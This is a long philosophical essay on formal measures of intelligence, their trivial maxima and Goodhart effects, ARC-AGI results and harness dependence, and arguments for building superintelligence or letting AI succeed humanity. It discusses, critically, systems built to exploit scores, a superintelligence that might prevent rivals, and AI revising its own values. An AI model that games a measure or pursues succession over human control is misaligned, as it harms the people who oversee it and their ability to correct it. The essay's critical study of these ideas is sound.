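A 1997 system by Schmidhuber makes such tricks harder to repeat. Its two competing modules propose computations and bet on the results. The loser gives up reward to the winner, so neither module can gain from a pattern that the other has already learned. This encourages the modules to keep learning, but their rewards always sum to zero, so a monist could not use the total to measure how much they have learned.

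Orseau's ideal agent gains nothing from puzzles like these or from mathematics, because with unlimited computing power it would see the answers at once. Proving that there are infinitely many primes, for example, rules out no environments, since the theorem is true in all of them. Yet most people who love intelligence for its own sake would count mathematics among its greatest achievements.

The agent's starting hypotheses also matter. For example, a warehouse might hold a billion sealed envelopes, each containing a 0 or a 1. If the agent's hypotheses differ about what is in each envelope, and it considers both digits equally likely, opening one is worth a full bit. The whole warehouse is then worth a billion bits, which is probably far more than the laws of physics. If its hypotheses instead describe the digits as random, opening the envelopes is worth nothing. The same choice of hypotheses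 would determine whether counting the roof tiles of Athens has any value.

A knowledge-seeker may eventually run out of things to learn, whatever weights it starts with. Suppose the true environment is deterministic and the agent initially gives it a weight of 2^−1,000. Once the agent has ruled out all the other environments, it will have gained 1,000 bits and have nothing left to gain, so every action will have the same value. Ring and Orseau's agents break ties by taking the action that comes first alphabetically, so an agent that fully understood its world would repeat that action forever and have no reason to preserve itself or the people it had studied.

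The monist could reply that the finished mind is the best possible outcome, because having knowledge is what matters, not gaining it. She would then need a way to score how much a mind knows. If she counts the bits of information it holds, a mind that has memorised the contents of a billion envelopes may score higher than one that understands physics. If she measures the share of its world that a mind understands, a mind whose world is only a dark room can get a perfect score.

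## What the measures have in common and how they might be repaired

Each measure so far ranks at or near the top something that few people would call the best thing there could be, such as a mind that understands everything about a dark room. Each also depends on choices that somebody has to make before using it to score anything.

| Measure | What it scores | What someone must choose first | What comes at or near the top |
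|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Test | Sensible replies to a judge | The judges and the length of the test | A machine with stored conversations |
| Legg and Hutter's Υ | Reward across all computable environments | The reference machine, which sets the weights | AIXI or, on a rigged machine, an agent that does nothing |
| Yudkowsky's optimisation power | How small a target the system hits | The system's preferences and a baseline | A robot that keeps an enormous drive blank |
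| Land's local order | Increase of order in one place | A baseline and the kinds of order that count | A huge crystal near absolute zero |
| Taylor's useful goals | Success at gathering energy, technology and so on | The situations and their weights | A hoarder that spends only on hoarding |
| Path entropy | Variety of possible futures | How far ahead to look | A cork in a storm |
| Empowerment | Results the agent's own actions can select | What the sensors can tell apart | A panel of idle switches |
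| Correct prediction | Accuracy about the next observation | Which observations to predict | An agent in a dark room |
| Surprise | Errors of prediction | The predictor that makes the errors | An agent watching static |
| Compression progress | Bits saved by learning | The data and the first compressor | A mind solving easy puzzles it made itself |
| Orseau's knowledge-seeking | Hypotheses ruled out | The starting hypotheses and their weights | An agent opening a billion envelopes |

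### What the choices do

The choices in the table are a problem because they can reverse the order in which a measure ranks things, not merely because someone has to make them. All measurement involves conventions, but switching from feet to metres changes every length by the same factor, so the longer of two roads is still the longer. AIXI gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine and at most 0.001 on another. The prisoner with 1,000 switches has far more empowerment than a free person if his sensors register the switches, and far less if they register only his location.

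Some of these choices are openly about goals, such as which outcomes earn reward. Others look technical but also determine which differences count. For example, an engineer who gives a nursing robot sensors for a patient's pulse but not for the position of idle switches has decided that the pulse matters more.

The repairs stop the crystal and the envelopes from ranking highly only if somebody decides what is worth ordering or learning. A monist could reply that these judgements only clarify what intelligence is, just as a physicist has to decide that temperature isn't colour. That may be true of some of them. But if the monist ranks physics above the envelopes because physics matters more, she is relying on a value other than intelligence.

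In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) similarly argue that anyone who picks a test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, is deciding which activities are worthwhile. They don't consider this a flaw, as long as people make the choice openly. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI by economically valuable work. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar propose a related test, whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested testing whether a machine can enter an average American home and make coffee. A trading program might pass Suleyman and Bhaskar's test and fail Wozniak's, and a household robot might do the reverse.

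They also argue that intelligence is a "thick" concept, which, like health, both describes and evaluates. If so, "intelligence is good" sounds obvious because the word already expresses approval. A formula keeps only the description, so whoever proposes it would have to argue separately that what it describes is good. The claim doesn't fit every use of the word, though. Bostrom calls his sand-counting machine superintelligent without approving of it, and people call criminals clever.

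### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control. People now apply this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to measures of every kind. Hackett gives the example of hospitals in *The biggest mistake in AI research*. A short stay is usually a sign of good care, but hospitals that are rewarded for short stays start sending patients home too soon.

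Hackett distinguishes a target, the property people care about, from a probe, which is easier to measure and normally correlates with the target. For example, length of stay is a probe for quality of care. A probe works as long as nobody has a reason to change it without changing the target.

Several measures in the table fail in ordinary cases, even when no one is trying to maximise them. Land's local order ranks cooling a litre of water above writing a novel, and path entropy gives a cork a high score. A biologist who only wanted to describe which animals are clever would have to reject or repair these measures.

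Empowerment works better. Animals that can do more and perceive more tend to be cleverer, and they don't evolve large numbers of controls they never use. The measure becomes unreliable when somebody builds a system to score well on it. Taylor's definition is similar, because the people and companies that gather resources most successfully usually spend them on something.

The difference matters because a measure that fails only when maximised can still be very useful. Legg and Veness, for example, could learn something about learning algorithms from the programs they sampled. Researchers who compare existing systems need not worry much about the fourth column of the table, provided that nobody has designed those systems to exploit the test.

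Goodhart's law assumes that the target is separate from the score, which raises a more awkward problem for a monist. If she objects that the switch panel's high score comes from a loophole, she concedes that intelligence is something other than what the formula measures, and she still has to define it. If she says that the formula defines intelligence, there is no loophole, and the panel really is the most intelligent thing in the room and, on her view, the most valuable.

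### A formula whose author accepted the result

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi made the second kind of reply about consciousness. His integrated information theory gives each system a number, Φ (phi), that is supposed to measure how conscious it is. The details have changed over the years, but the basic idea is to compare a whole with its parts:

1. Cut the system in two, so that neither part can affect the other.
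2. Work out how much less the separated parts reveal about the system's past and future states than the whole does.
3. Repeat this for every possible cut and find the one that loses least. The loss at that cut is Φ.

A panel of 1,000 unconnected switches has a Φ of zero, because cutting it in two loses no information. Φ therefore avoids the problem with empowerment, on which such a panel scores highest.

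But in a 2014 blog post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that Φ also has trivial maxima. Simple, regular networks of logic gates, such as square grids, can have arbitrarily large Φ while doing nothing that resembles thought. Cutting a square grid of *n* gates in half severs about √*n* connections (100 for a grid of 10,000 gates), and Φ grows at roughly the same rate. A single row of gates has very little Φ however long it is, because one cut in the middle severs hardly anything. According to the theory, a large enough grid would therefore be more conscious than a person, and Aaronson took this to refute the theory.

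Tononi accepted the result and kept the theory. He answered that intuitions about what can be conscious are unreliable, and that a theory should start from the features of experience itself, such as its unity. He also pointed out that people who lose their cerebellum remain conscious, even though it contains most of the brain's neurons, which the theory attributes to its circuits being divided into separate modules. He thought that if a theory does well in the cases we can check, we should take it seriously in the ones we can't. Aaronson replied that a theory that gets the clearest cases wrong is no longer about what people mean by consciousness. The theory is still controversial, and in 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience.

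A defender of intelligence could accept that the switch panel is intelligent, just as Tononi accepted that the grid is conscious. Her position would be consistent, but she would have less to support it. Tononi may be right about the grid, because nobody can look inside it and confirm that it feels nothing. But most measures of intelligence concern what a system can do, and we can see that the panel can only set switches.

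Her evidence is also different. People who think intelligence is good for its own sake are usually thinking of minds like Newton's or Emmy Noether's. If a formula ranks the panel above both, admiration for Noether is no longer evidence that what the formula measures is valuable. And Tononi accepted only a claim about which things are conscious, whereas a monist would have to say something like "the best possible universe is full of panels", which Tononi never had to say about grids.

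### From agents to worlds

Tononi's theory includes a rule for counting minds. When conscious systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ counts, so a brain and its left half aren't two minds. Measures of intelligence generally have no such rule, but a monist needs one to compare futures.

Suppose one world contains a single mind that scores 0.9, and another contains 10,000 minds that score 0.5 each. The second world has the higher total, 5,000 to 0.9, but the first has the higher maximum and the higher average, both 0.9 to 0.5. The scores alone can't settle which rule for combining them is right, so two monists who agreed about the intelligence of every mind could still disagree about which world to create.

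Adding up the scores leads to something like what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion: if total happiness is what counts, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose lives are wonderful. If a thermostat scores 0.0001, just over 9,000 thermostats are better than a mind that scores 0.9. Utilitarians have argued about the original problem for decades without agreeing on an answer, so it isn't unique to monists about intelligence.

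The sum also depends on what counts as a single mind. If the mind that scores 0.9 were split into two minds scoring 0.5 each, the total would rise to 1, although both new minds would be less intelligent than the original. If the 10,000 minds cooperated so closely that they became a single mind scoring 0.95, the total would fall from 5,000 to 0.95. Negarestani, who thinks intelligence is collective, would presumably regard this merger as progress.

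Copies are a further problem, because the 10,000 minds might be the same program running on 10,000 identical computers, all having the same thought at the same moment. If each copy counts, the total is still 5,000, and the easiest way to improve the universe may be to make more copies of whatever mind already exists. If identical copies count only once, the second world's total drops to 0.5 and the first world ranks higher. But then a trivial change to each copy, such as a different favourite colour, would raise the total to 5,000 again, and it is hard to believe that such a small change could add so much value.

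One way to avoid the jump is to score a world by the best performance available in each environment. Suppose there are two environments with equal weight. A poet scores 1 in the first and 0 in the second, and an engineer does the reverse. Each scores 0.5 alone, but a world with both scores 1. A second poet adds nothing if she is identical to the first, and very little if she is slightly better. This measure seems closer to what people mean when they say a world is rich in intelligence. It also implies that people who aren't the best in any environment contribute nothing, so nothing would be lost if they all died.

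A monist could try to soften this by giving some credit to the second-best and third-best performers. She would then have to decide how much redundancy is worth having, and why. A spare engineer is useful in case the first one falls ill, but that is a reason to value him as a means.

### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a repair in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because programmers can supply the skill themselves or buy it with enough training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. In simplified form, his formula is:

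Intelligence = average over tasks of [weight × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

The weight sets how much each task counts. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has trained on. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system started with, and experience is the relevant information it has received since. The last three are fractions of the information needed for a solution.

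Suppose two systems end up equally skilled at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both started with priors of 0.1. If one needed experience of 0.4 and the other needed 1.9, their ratios are 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1 and 0.5/(0.1 + 1.9) = 0.25, so the quicker learner scores four times as high.

Hackett explains that Chollet wants systems to handle cases that neither they nor their developers have met before. This requirement deals well with Block's conversation machine, whose wit came from its programmers, because developers who can write down the answers in advance have already met the cases.

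The drawback of Chollet's measure is that somebody has to choose the range of tasks, and he deliberately chooses human ones. According to Hackett, he accepts that the concept of intelligence is centred on humans, and that definitions of it are only more or less useful for different purposes. His choice suits an engineer who wants machines that can learn what people learn. But a monist who adopted the measure would have to say that only learning human skills quickly has final value. An alien that found human tasks baffling but quickly mastered subjects no human could follow would then be worth very little.

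The formula also puts the knowledge a system starts with in the denominator. If two minds become equally skilled after the same experience, the one that knew less at the start scores higher. This makes sense for measuring learning ability, but the monist would have to regard a newborn mind's understanding of medicine as a defect.

Chollet measures information with Kolmogorov complexity, so his exact formula, like Legg and Hutter's, is uncomputable and depends on a reference machine. In practice, researchers use a benchmark instead.

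### What the ARC results show

Chollet's benchmark, ARC-AGI, is a set of puzzles. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, says it measures general intelligence by how efficiently a solver acquires skills. In the early versions, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

Hackett notes that the prize competitions of 2024 and 2025 scored only skill, apart from limits on computing resources. Chollet expected that no inefficient system could score well on unpredictable puzzles, but Hackett thinks the results proved him wrong. The 2024 winners solved 53.5% of the puzzles with a language model trained on large numbers of artificial examples, then on variants of each test puzzle. The 2025 winners modified the same system, made more and better artificial data, and scored 24% on a harder version of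 the test, on which the 2024 method scored 16.5%. Hackett concludes that the 2025 system was more skilful but probably less intelligent by Chollet's definition, because it needed more data. OpenAI's o3 model, which was too large to enter the competition, scored 87.5% in December 2024, at a listed price of $456,000 for 100 puzzles.

Hackett thinks no design could avoid this. Developers need to know roughly what a test involves to build something that can take it, and any such knowledge helps them prepare for it in unintelligent ways. This seems right as a warning about benchmarks, though it doesn't show that every high score comes from such preparation. He also argues that training with rewards can never produce real intelligence, because an intelligent system must have goals of its own. This claim is much harder to support, and it adds a requirement about goals to the definition.

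ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, comes closer to Chollet's definition. It consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal, and it counts the actions the player takes. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, and its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it.

Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat that baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. The foundation had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines.

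The overall score depended heavily on the test harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets the model decide which notes to keep. It scored 99.9%, and the run cost less, with a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% on the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result on the standard one. OpenAI had already found this effect in an earlier model, which it describes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

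Both results are valid. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between models from different companies, while the other harness shows what Astra can do with the tools its makers designed for it. People also do better when they can take notes. But the measure was supposed to score an agent, and someone had to decide whether the agent was the model alone or the model with its memory system.

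Someone who values efficient learning for its own sake must also say whether to save actions, energy or money. Astra was more efficient than people in actions, but not in energy. ARC Prize estimates that a human brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game. It paid its human players about $12.78 per game before bonuses, so the $18,817 that Astra's best run cost would have paid for roughly 1,470 human attempts.

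Newer scores show the same pattern. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with its own company's harness and 70.3% with the standard one. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with its company's harness and 49.8% with the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%. These figures come from a small technology news site, so they need some caution. The competition result is better supported, because *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), a press release about the winning team, also gives the team's score of 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the benchmark.

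ARC Prize did not call Astra an AGI. It had said from the start that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't prove general intelligence, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The foundation is now planning ARC-AGI-4, which according to Faisal will test whether systems can invent new ideas. This is a reasonable way to study progress, but with each new version people decide again which abilities matter most, after seeing what machines can already do.

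A monist would find another limit in the series. The series measures the remaining gap between AI and human learning. If a future system learned every human skill faster than any person could, that gap would be closed and could shrink no further, so the series couldn't show whether a still greater mind would be better.

### Adding constraints

A different repair is to require intelligence to work within limits. Vastola (2025), in *What is intelligence?*, adds the words "under constraints" to the physicist Max Tegmark's definition of intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals. He imagines a book that tells its reader how to achieve any possible goal. Unlike Block, he would call the book intelligent. But the book couldn't exist, because it would be too large for the observable universe even if each page fitted on an atom.

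According to Vastola, limits of this kind explain much of what we admire in minds. A person who can't memorise every possible sum learns a rule for addition, and a person who doesn't know in advance which rule will work has to learn from mistakes. A mind with unlimited memory and complete information wouldn't need to do either.

This is a good account of why intelligence takes the forms it does, and it removes the trivial maxima that are too big to build, such as the table of AIXI's moves. But small ones remain, since a panel of switches fits on a desk and a mind could solve its own easy puzzles on a small computer.

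The word "complex" might exclude some of these. Keeping a drive blank is a simple goal, so a robot that does it would get little credit. But a robot could instead keep the drive filled with one particular string of random digits. The shortest description of that string is about as long as the string itself, so this goal is as complex as any goal about the drive's contents could be, though it is just as pointless as keeping the drive blank. Vastola would probably say he didn't mean complexity in this sense, and most readers will know roughly what he did mean. To put it in a formula, he would have to specify which complex goals are interesting.

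### Combining the measures

If each measure has a different weakness, combining them might work better. A combined measure could require an agent to earn reward, keep its options open and continue learning. The switch panel would then fail two of the three requirements.

The best-known combined measure of human intelligence is *g*, a single factor that psychologists extract from people's scores on many different tests. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, so one number can summarise much of their performance. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe critics who object that this correlation doesn't show that a single ability causes it, since several other arrangements of causes could produce the same scores. A more modest defence is that *g* is just shorthand for the correlation. That is enough for describing people, because their abilities tend to go together. Machines'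 abilities needn't, and a designer who wanted a high combined score could deliberately build a machine whose abilities don't.

The monist also needs a way to combine the two scores. Legg and Hutter's score never exceeds 1, while empowerment has no upper limit, so in a simple sum the switches would outweigh everything else. Multiplying the scores gives zero whenever either one is zero, which rules out the bare panel. But a mediocre agent with an Υ of 0.5 and 1,000 switches would score 500, while a brilliant one with an Υ of 0.9 that can walk about in an open field, which gave 14.3 bits, would score only about 12.9. Another 1,000 switches would double the mediocre agent's score.

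She could cap each score or convert them all to a common scale. The caps she chooses then determine how many options are worth how much skill, and neither formula specifies that trade-off.

She could also avoid weighting the scores by ranking one agent above another only if it does at least as well on every score and better on at least one. But this leaves most pairs unranked. Nothing could ever rank above whatever has the most switches, because nothing would beat it at empowerment. Leike and Hutter's result about Pareto optimality is an extreme case of the same difficulty.

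Adding more measures makes it harder for a system to rank top by accident, so it is a sensible precaution when testing AI systems. But a designer who set out to maximise the combined score could still build a machine with a trick for each part of the formula. The monist would have to examine that machine like all the others. If it looked worthless, she might be tempted to add a term for friendship or enjoyment, which would make her a pluralist.

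### Doing without a definition

Perhaps nobody needs a formula for intelligence. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares recommend treating "intelligence" as a label for a natural phenomenon we don't yet understand well. Humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in chemistry in the last thirty years and chimpanzees have won none. Something about human brains explains the difference, whatever we call it. People made fire, and were burned by it, long before they understood combustion.

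Vastola reports a similar argument by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. The Wright brothers improved their aeroplanes from short hops to flights of many miles without settling what counts as flying, and we can likewise see that AI models are improving without defining intelligence. Vastola accepts this but thinks a working definition helps people see what they are looking for.

Sohl-Dickstein and the supplement are right that clear examples are enough for building things and noticing danger. But someone who wants as much of a thing as possible also has to decide the unclear cases. The Wright brothers wanted to carry people through the air, so they never had to decide whether a satellite is flying, or a speck of dust that drifts on the wind for weeks. A person who believed that flight was the only thing of final value would have to decide, because if dust counts, the best future may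 be one full of drifting dust.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't have this problem, since they don't think that more intelligence is always better. Land does value its growth above all, but he makes his case without a formula and doesn't treat the lack of one as a difficulty. Chollet, who isn't a monist, concedes most clearly that definitions of intelligence are only more or less useful for particular purposes. If he is right, a monist can't say which definition to use until she has some purpose besides increasing intelligence.

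She may still hope for a better definition, since mathematicians have made vague ideas precise before. Until the 1930s, nobody had an exact definition of what a person could calculate by following rules. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing then proposed definitions that looked quite different but turned out to describe exactly the same functions, which persuaded most mathematicians that they had found the right idea. Definitions of intelligence haven't converged like this. For example, static is ideal viewing for an agent that seeks surprise but worthless to one that seeks compression progress. This is some evidence that the definitions measure different things, though it doesn't show that they will never converge.

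It is harder to argue that no formula is possible. Hibbard's no-free-lunch result doesn't rule one out, because it applies only to measures that weight all environments equally.

So the result is compatible with a monist's belief that one set of weights is correct but nobody has found it yet. Her view could be true even if she doesn't know the weights, just as a hedonist can think pleasure is the only good without having a formula for it. But to look for the weights, she would have to ask why curing a disease should count for more than setting a switch. She couldn't answer that it takes more intelligence, because she would need the weights to judge that.

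## Arguments for building superintelligence for its own sake

Most people who want a superintelligence want it for the cures, wealth or scientific discoveries it might bring. A few think we should build one even if it brought none of these. Some believe that intelligence is good in itself and that a superintelligence would have a great deal of it. Others say that nobody knows what is good in itself, and that a superintelligence could find out.

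### The direct argument

People rarely state the case from the value of intelligence in full, but it needs something like these premises:

1. Intelligence is good for its own sake.
2. More intelligence is always better than less.
3. A superintelligence would have far more of it than anything that exists now.
4. Nothing lost in building one would outweigh the gain.

If all four premises are true, we should build a superintelligence if we can. A pluralist could accept the first premise, but the fourth is easier for a monist to accept because she counts only losses of intelligence as losses.

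People can believe that intelligence is good without having a measure of it, as they do with friendship. A rough ranking is enough to claim that a superintelligence would have far more intelligence than people. By definition, it greatly exceeds them in virtually every domain, so it ranks above them under almost any weighting of the domains.

*David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, a summary of the philosopher's article, reports a similar view of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI makes itself more intelligent and so better at improving itself again. Chalmers thinks this could happen even if there is no general intelligence to measure. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists the computer scientist Toby Walsh's objection that forecasts of an explosion predict ever faster growth in intelligence although it isn't clear how to measure intelligence. This counts against confident claims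 about how fast intelligence would grow, but a machine that does everything better than we do would be more intelligent than us on any scale.

It is harder to show that more intelligence is always better. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for the forthcoming book *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries*, argues that intelligence doesn't lie on a single scale. Caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees have very different abilities, which mostly suit their surroundings. Extra abilities might even harm an animal if they use too much energy or bring in more information than it can sort through.

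That last point is about usefulness, so a person who values intelligence for its own sake can accept it. The point about scales is a bigger problem for her. If a bat is better at finding moths in the dark and a chimpanzee is better with tools, neither has "more" intelligence until somebody weights the two abilities. She could limit her premise to cases where one mind is better at everything. That would often rank a superintelligence above a person, but she couldn't use it to decide which of two superintelligences with different strengths to build.

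Most of the chapter is about whether a superintelligence would solve problems such as climate change. It argues that a maximally intelligent one might calculate for so long that its answer would come too late, and that a useful one would have to think in more limited, more human ways. This is plausible, although the chapter's doubts about current AI rest largely on criticism of models that companies have since greatly improved. But the chapter sets aside people who want superintelligence "for SI's sake", who might not mind a late answer.

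### How the scale can decide the matter

The claim that nothing lost would outweigh the gain compares the sizes of a gain and a loss, so it needs more than a ranking. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) gives an example of how much can depend on the numbers.

Nothing can score higher than AIXI on the measure Hutter devised with Legg, so intelligence has an upper limit. Hutter compares this to games. Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy, and no player can be more intelligent at the game than one who follows it, however fast their computer. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it would take too much computing, so players can only approach it.

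Suppose chess programs keep improving, and the best one at time *t* has intelligence *t*, where 1 is perfect play. Intelligence never passes 1, so it doesn't explode. But if we measure it by 1/(1 − I) instead of I, a program that scored 0.9 now scores 10, one that scored 0.99 scores 100, and the scores go to infinity as *t* approaches 1, even though the programs and their order haven't changed. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since a program that scores 0.001 more than another is only a tiny bit better.

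Whether a monist should build a superintelligence could depend on the choice of scale. Suppose, for simplicity, that a world gets the score of its best mind. People score 0.5, a superintelligence would score 0.9, and a world with no minds scores 0. A project has an even chance of producing the superintelligence or killing everyone and leaving no minds.

| | No minds | People only | Superintelligence | The project |
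|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale, I | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| New scale, 1/(1 − I) | 1 | 2 | 10 | 5.5 |

The project is worse than leaving things as they are on the original scale, but nearly three times as good on the new one. Two monists could agree about which minds are more intelligent and about every probability, yet still disagree about whether to risk everybody's life. A pluralist has the same problem and must also decide how much intelligence would make up for losing other good things, such as friendship.

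The upper limit raises a doubt about premise 3 as well. If people were already close to it, a superintelligence could have only slightly more of what matters. Hutter doubts that we are and sees no good argument for it, but he can't rule it out. He adds that a tiny difference between two agents close to the limit might decide which of them survives, as a split second can decide a race. The difference would then have important effects, but it wouldn't make the winner much more valuable in itself.

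### Faster or more intelligent?

Some of what people call an intelligence explosion might only be an increase in speed. Hutter repeats a well-known argument that starts from computers doubling in speed every two years. Once AIs as capable as humans do the research, they take two years to double their own speed. Working twice as fast, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. These periods add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4), so in theory the AIs would reach infinite speed by then, though physical limits would presumably prevent it.

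Hutter imagines a society of minds living in a computer simulation. If the computer speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the minds notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. People watching from outside see the minds become too fast to follow. Eventually they may see only noise, because data compressed as far as possible looks random. Hutter therefore asks in what sense intelligence has exploded.

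A monist has to decide whether speeding up the minds made anything better, since they have the same thoughts as before, only sooner. She could say that more thoughts per year are better, but if the universe can supply only a limited total amount of computing, going faster uses it up earlier without producing more thoughts.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that an intelligence explosion could level off well below the limits of intelligence, and that different explosions could end at different levels. Someone who wants as much intelligence as possible therefore has reason to be careful about which one they start, especially if the first superintelligence could prevent anyone from starting another.

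### Building minds to find out what matters

*Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a mailing-list message from November of that year, announced a web page offering an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Yudkowsky, then 17, used "the Singularity" to mean the arrival of minds smarter than human ones. Two weeks later, in *Re: Singularity-worship*, a message to the same list, he defined smartness as "the measure of what you see as obvious", together with what you can invent and comprehend. This definition gives only a rough ranking, which was enough for his argument.

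Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* that "our role in the cosmos is to become or create our successors". His reasoning is roughly that we don't know what ultimately matters, or whether anything does. If nothing matters, it makes no difference what we do, but if something does, minds much more intelligent than ours have a better chance of discovering it. So we should build them and leave the question to them.

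He gave a more formal version in a 1999 email to Bostrom, *Re: FAQ Additions*. Let *p* be the probability that at least one goal has any value. The expected value of an action is then:

p × (its value if something matters) + (1 − p) × 0

Suppose one action would be worth 10 if something matters and another would be worth 4. If the probability *p* that something matters is 0.5, their expected values are 5 and 2. If *p* is 0.01, they are 0.1 and 0.04. The first action stays better as long as *p* isn't zero, so we can ignore the possibility that nothing matters.

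Yudkowsky thought that an AI with no goals could reason this way too. It would act as if some unknown goal, G, had value. If it also knew that thinking about a goal generally helps to achieve it, its first task would be to think about G.

The arithmetic is right, but it removes only the possibility that nothing matters and doesn't help to choose among the things that might. G might be to create as many minds as possible, or it might be to prevent suffering, in which case creating minds could be a terrible mistake. The figures of 10 and 4 therefore need a separate justification.

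A defender can reply that nearly every candidate for G gives us a reason to want to know what G is, and this is the strongest part of the argument. But knowing helps only if whoever finds out acts on it, and if the search doesn't destroy what turns out to matter, which could include human lives.

A commenter on *Real meaning of life has been found*, a forum post that defends the old argument, asks why a mind with no goals would carry out the calculation. A mind that already has a goal, such as a paperclip maximiser, could learn that another goal is the valuable one and still keep its own.

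In the 1999 exchange, Bostrom argued that if there is an objective morality, superintelligences should discover it whatever values they start with. He therefore suggested starting them with respect for human rights and letting them revise it once they know what they are doing. Yudkowsky answered that he would be happy with this, though he preferred to explain such goals to an AI and feared that imposing them might drive it insane. Even if superintelligences would discover an objective morality, that is no reason to build them without safeguards or to hurry.

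It is also unclear how anyone would recognise the right answer. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that natural selection shaped our moral beliefs in ways that should make us doubt them. These arguments support drastic changes to human values, and an AI that accepted one might drastically change its own. Someone who built the AI to discover what matters might regard this as a success, but it might equally be a mistake. People who needed the AI because they couldn't answer the question themselves would struggle to tell which it was.

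### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky gave up the argument in stages. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he treated whether a new mind would benefit the world as a separate question from how to create it. In *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), he asked whether someone with infinite time could have infinite fun without needing exponentially more computing power for each extra bit of fun, a question that a person who cared only about intelligence would have little reason to raise.

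He later explained the error in his essay *That Tiny Note of Discord*. His younger self had assumed, without noticing, that an argument that would persuade every possible mind must have a *right* conclusion. But even if every sufficiently intelligent mind concluded that it should gather energy, we could still ask whether gathering energy is right, as Moore would have pointed out. In *Beyond the Reach of God*, he traced the mistake to something less intellectual, a reluctance to accept that the future could really go wrong.

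Eliezer Yudkowsky's change of mind isn't itself an argument against his earlier view. *What does Eliezer Yudkowsky think of the meaning of life now*, a LessWrong question, quotes what appears to be his remark that anything from before about 2003 is "me as a kid". A reader there replies that the old Yudkowsky was right and the new one let his emotions guide him, but doesn't address the reasons he gave for changing his mind, which still need an answer.

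By 2009 Yudkowsky held nearly the opposite view. His essay "Value is Fragile" claimed that any future not shaped by detailed inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains the idea with some of Yudkowsky's examples. A future missing only boredom might repeat a single excellent experience forever. Without contact with reality, people might spend eternity in machines that give them pleasant illusions. Without consciousness, a civilisation could flourish with nobody there to enjoy it.

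If Yudkowsky is right, maximising intelligence alone is about the worst plan available, because it leaves out nearly everything on his list. The monist will reply, as she could to Moore, that she thinks boredom and contact with reality matter only for their effect on intelligence.

Carlsmith has a different worry, which is that the argument for fragility also applies to differences between people. The argument is that two goals may agree in ordinary cases but diverge completely when somebody pursues one of them to the limit. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with the pleasant illusions. By Yudkowsky's standard, their ideal future might be worth no more than one full of paperclips, even though their morality is human. Carlsmith thinks that many people would do much better than paperclips, and that nobody has a watertight argument that a slightly wrong goal always ends in disaster.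 Fragility is therefore a good reason to be wary of a formula with only one term, but it doesn't prove that every future without human values is worthless.

Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky's conclusion from the start. In the comments reproduced in *What is human morals and metamorals?*, he asks whether the universe was terribly lucky to have produced human-like values. Another commenter replies that any species that evolves intelligence will approve of the values it evolved with. An advocate of superintelligence could use this reply to discount our attachment to our own values, but the same reasoning would apply to her attachment to intelligence.

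### The advocates of succession

Some people now argue openly that AI should succeed humanity. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the idea as gradually gaining momentum. But its best-known advocates value other things besides intelligence.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable. His four premises were that humanity has no single authority that could decide how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He encouraged people to think of succession positively, perhaps by regarding the new minds as their offspring.

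None of the four steps includes the claim that the outcome is good. The last one resembles Land's claim that competition favours intelligence, and it has the same difficulties. Sutton also said that the change should be voluntary, which a monist cannot count as a separate value.

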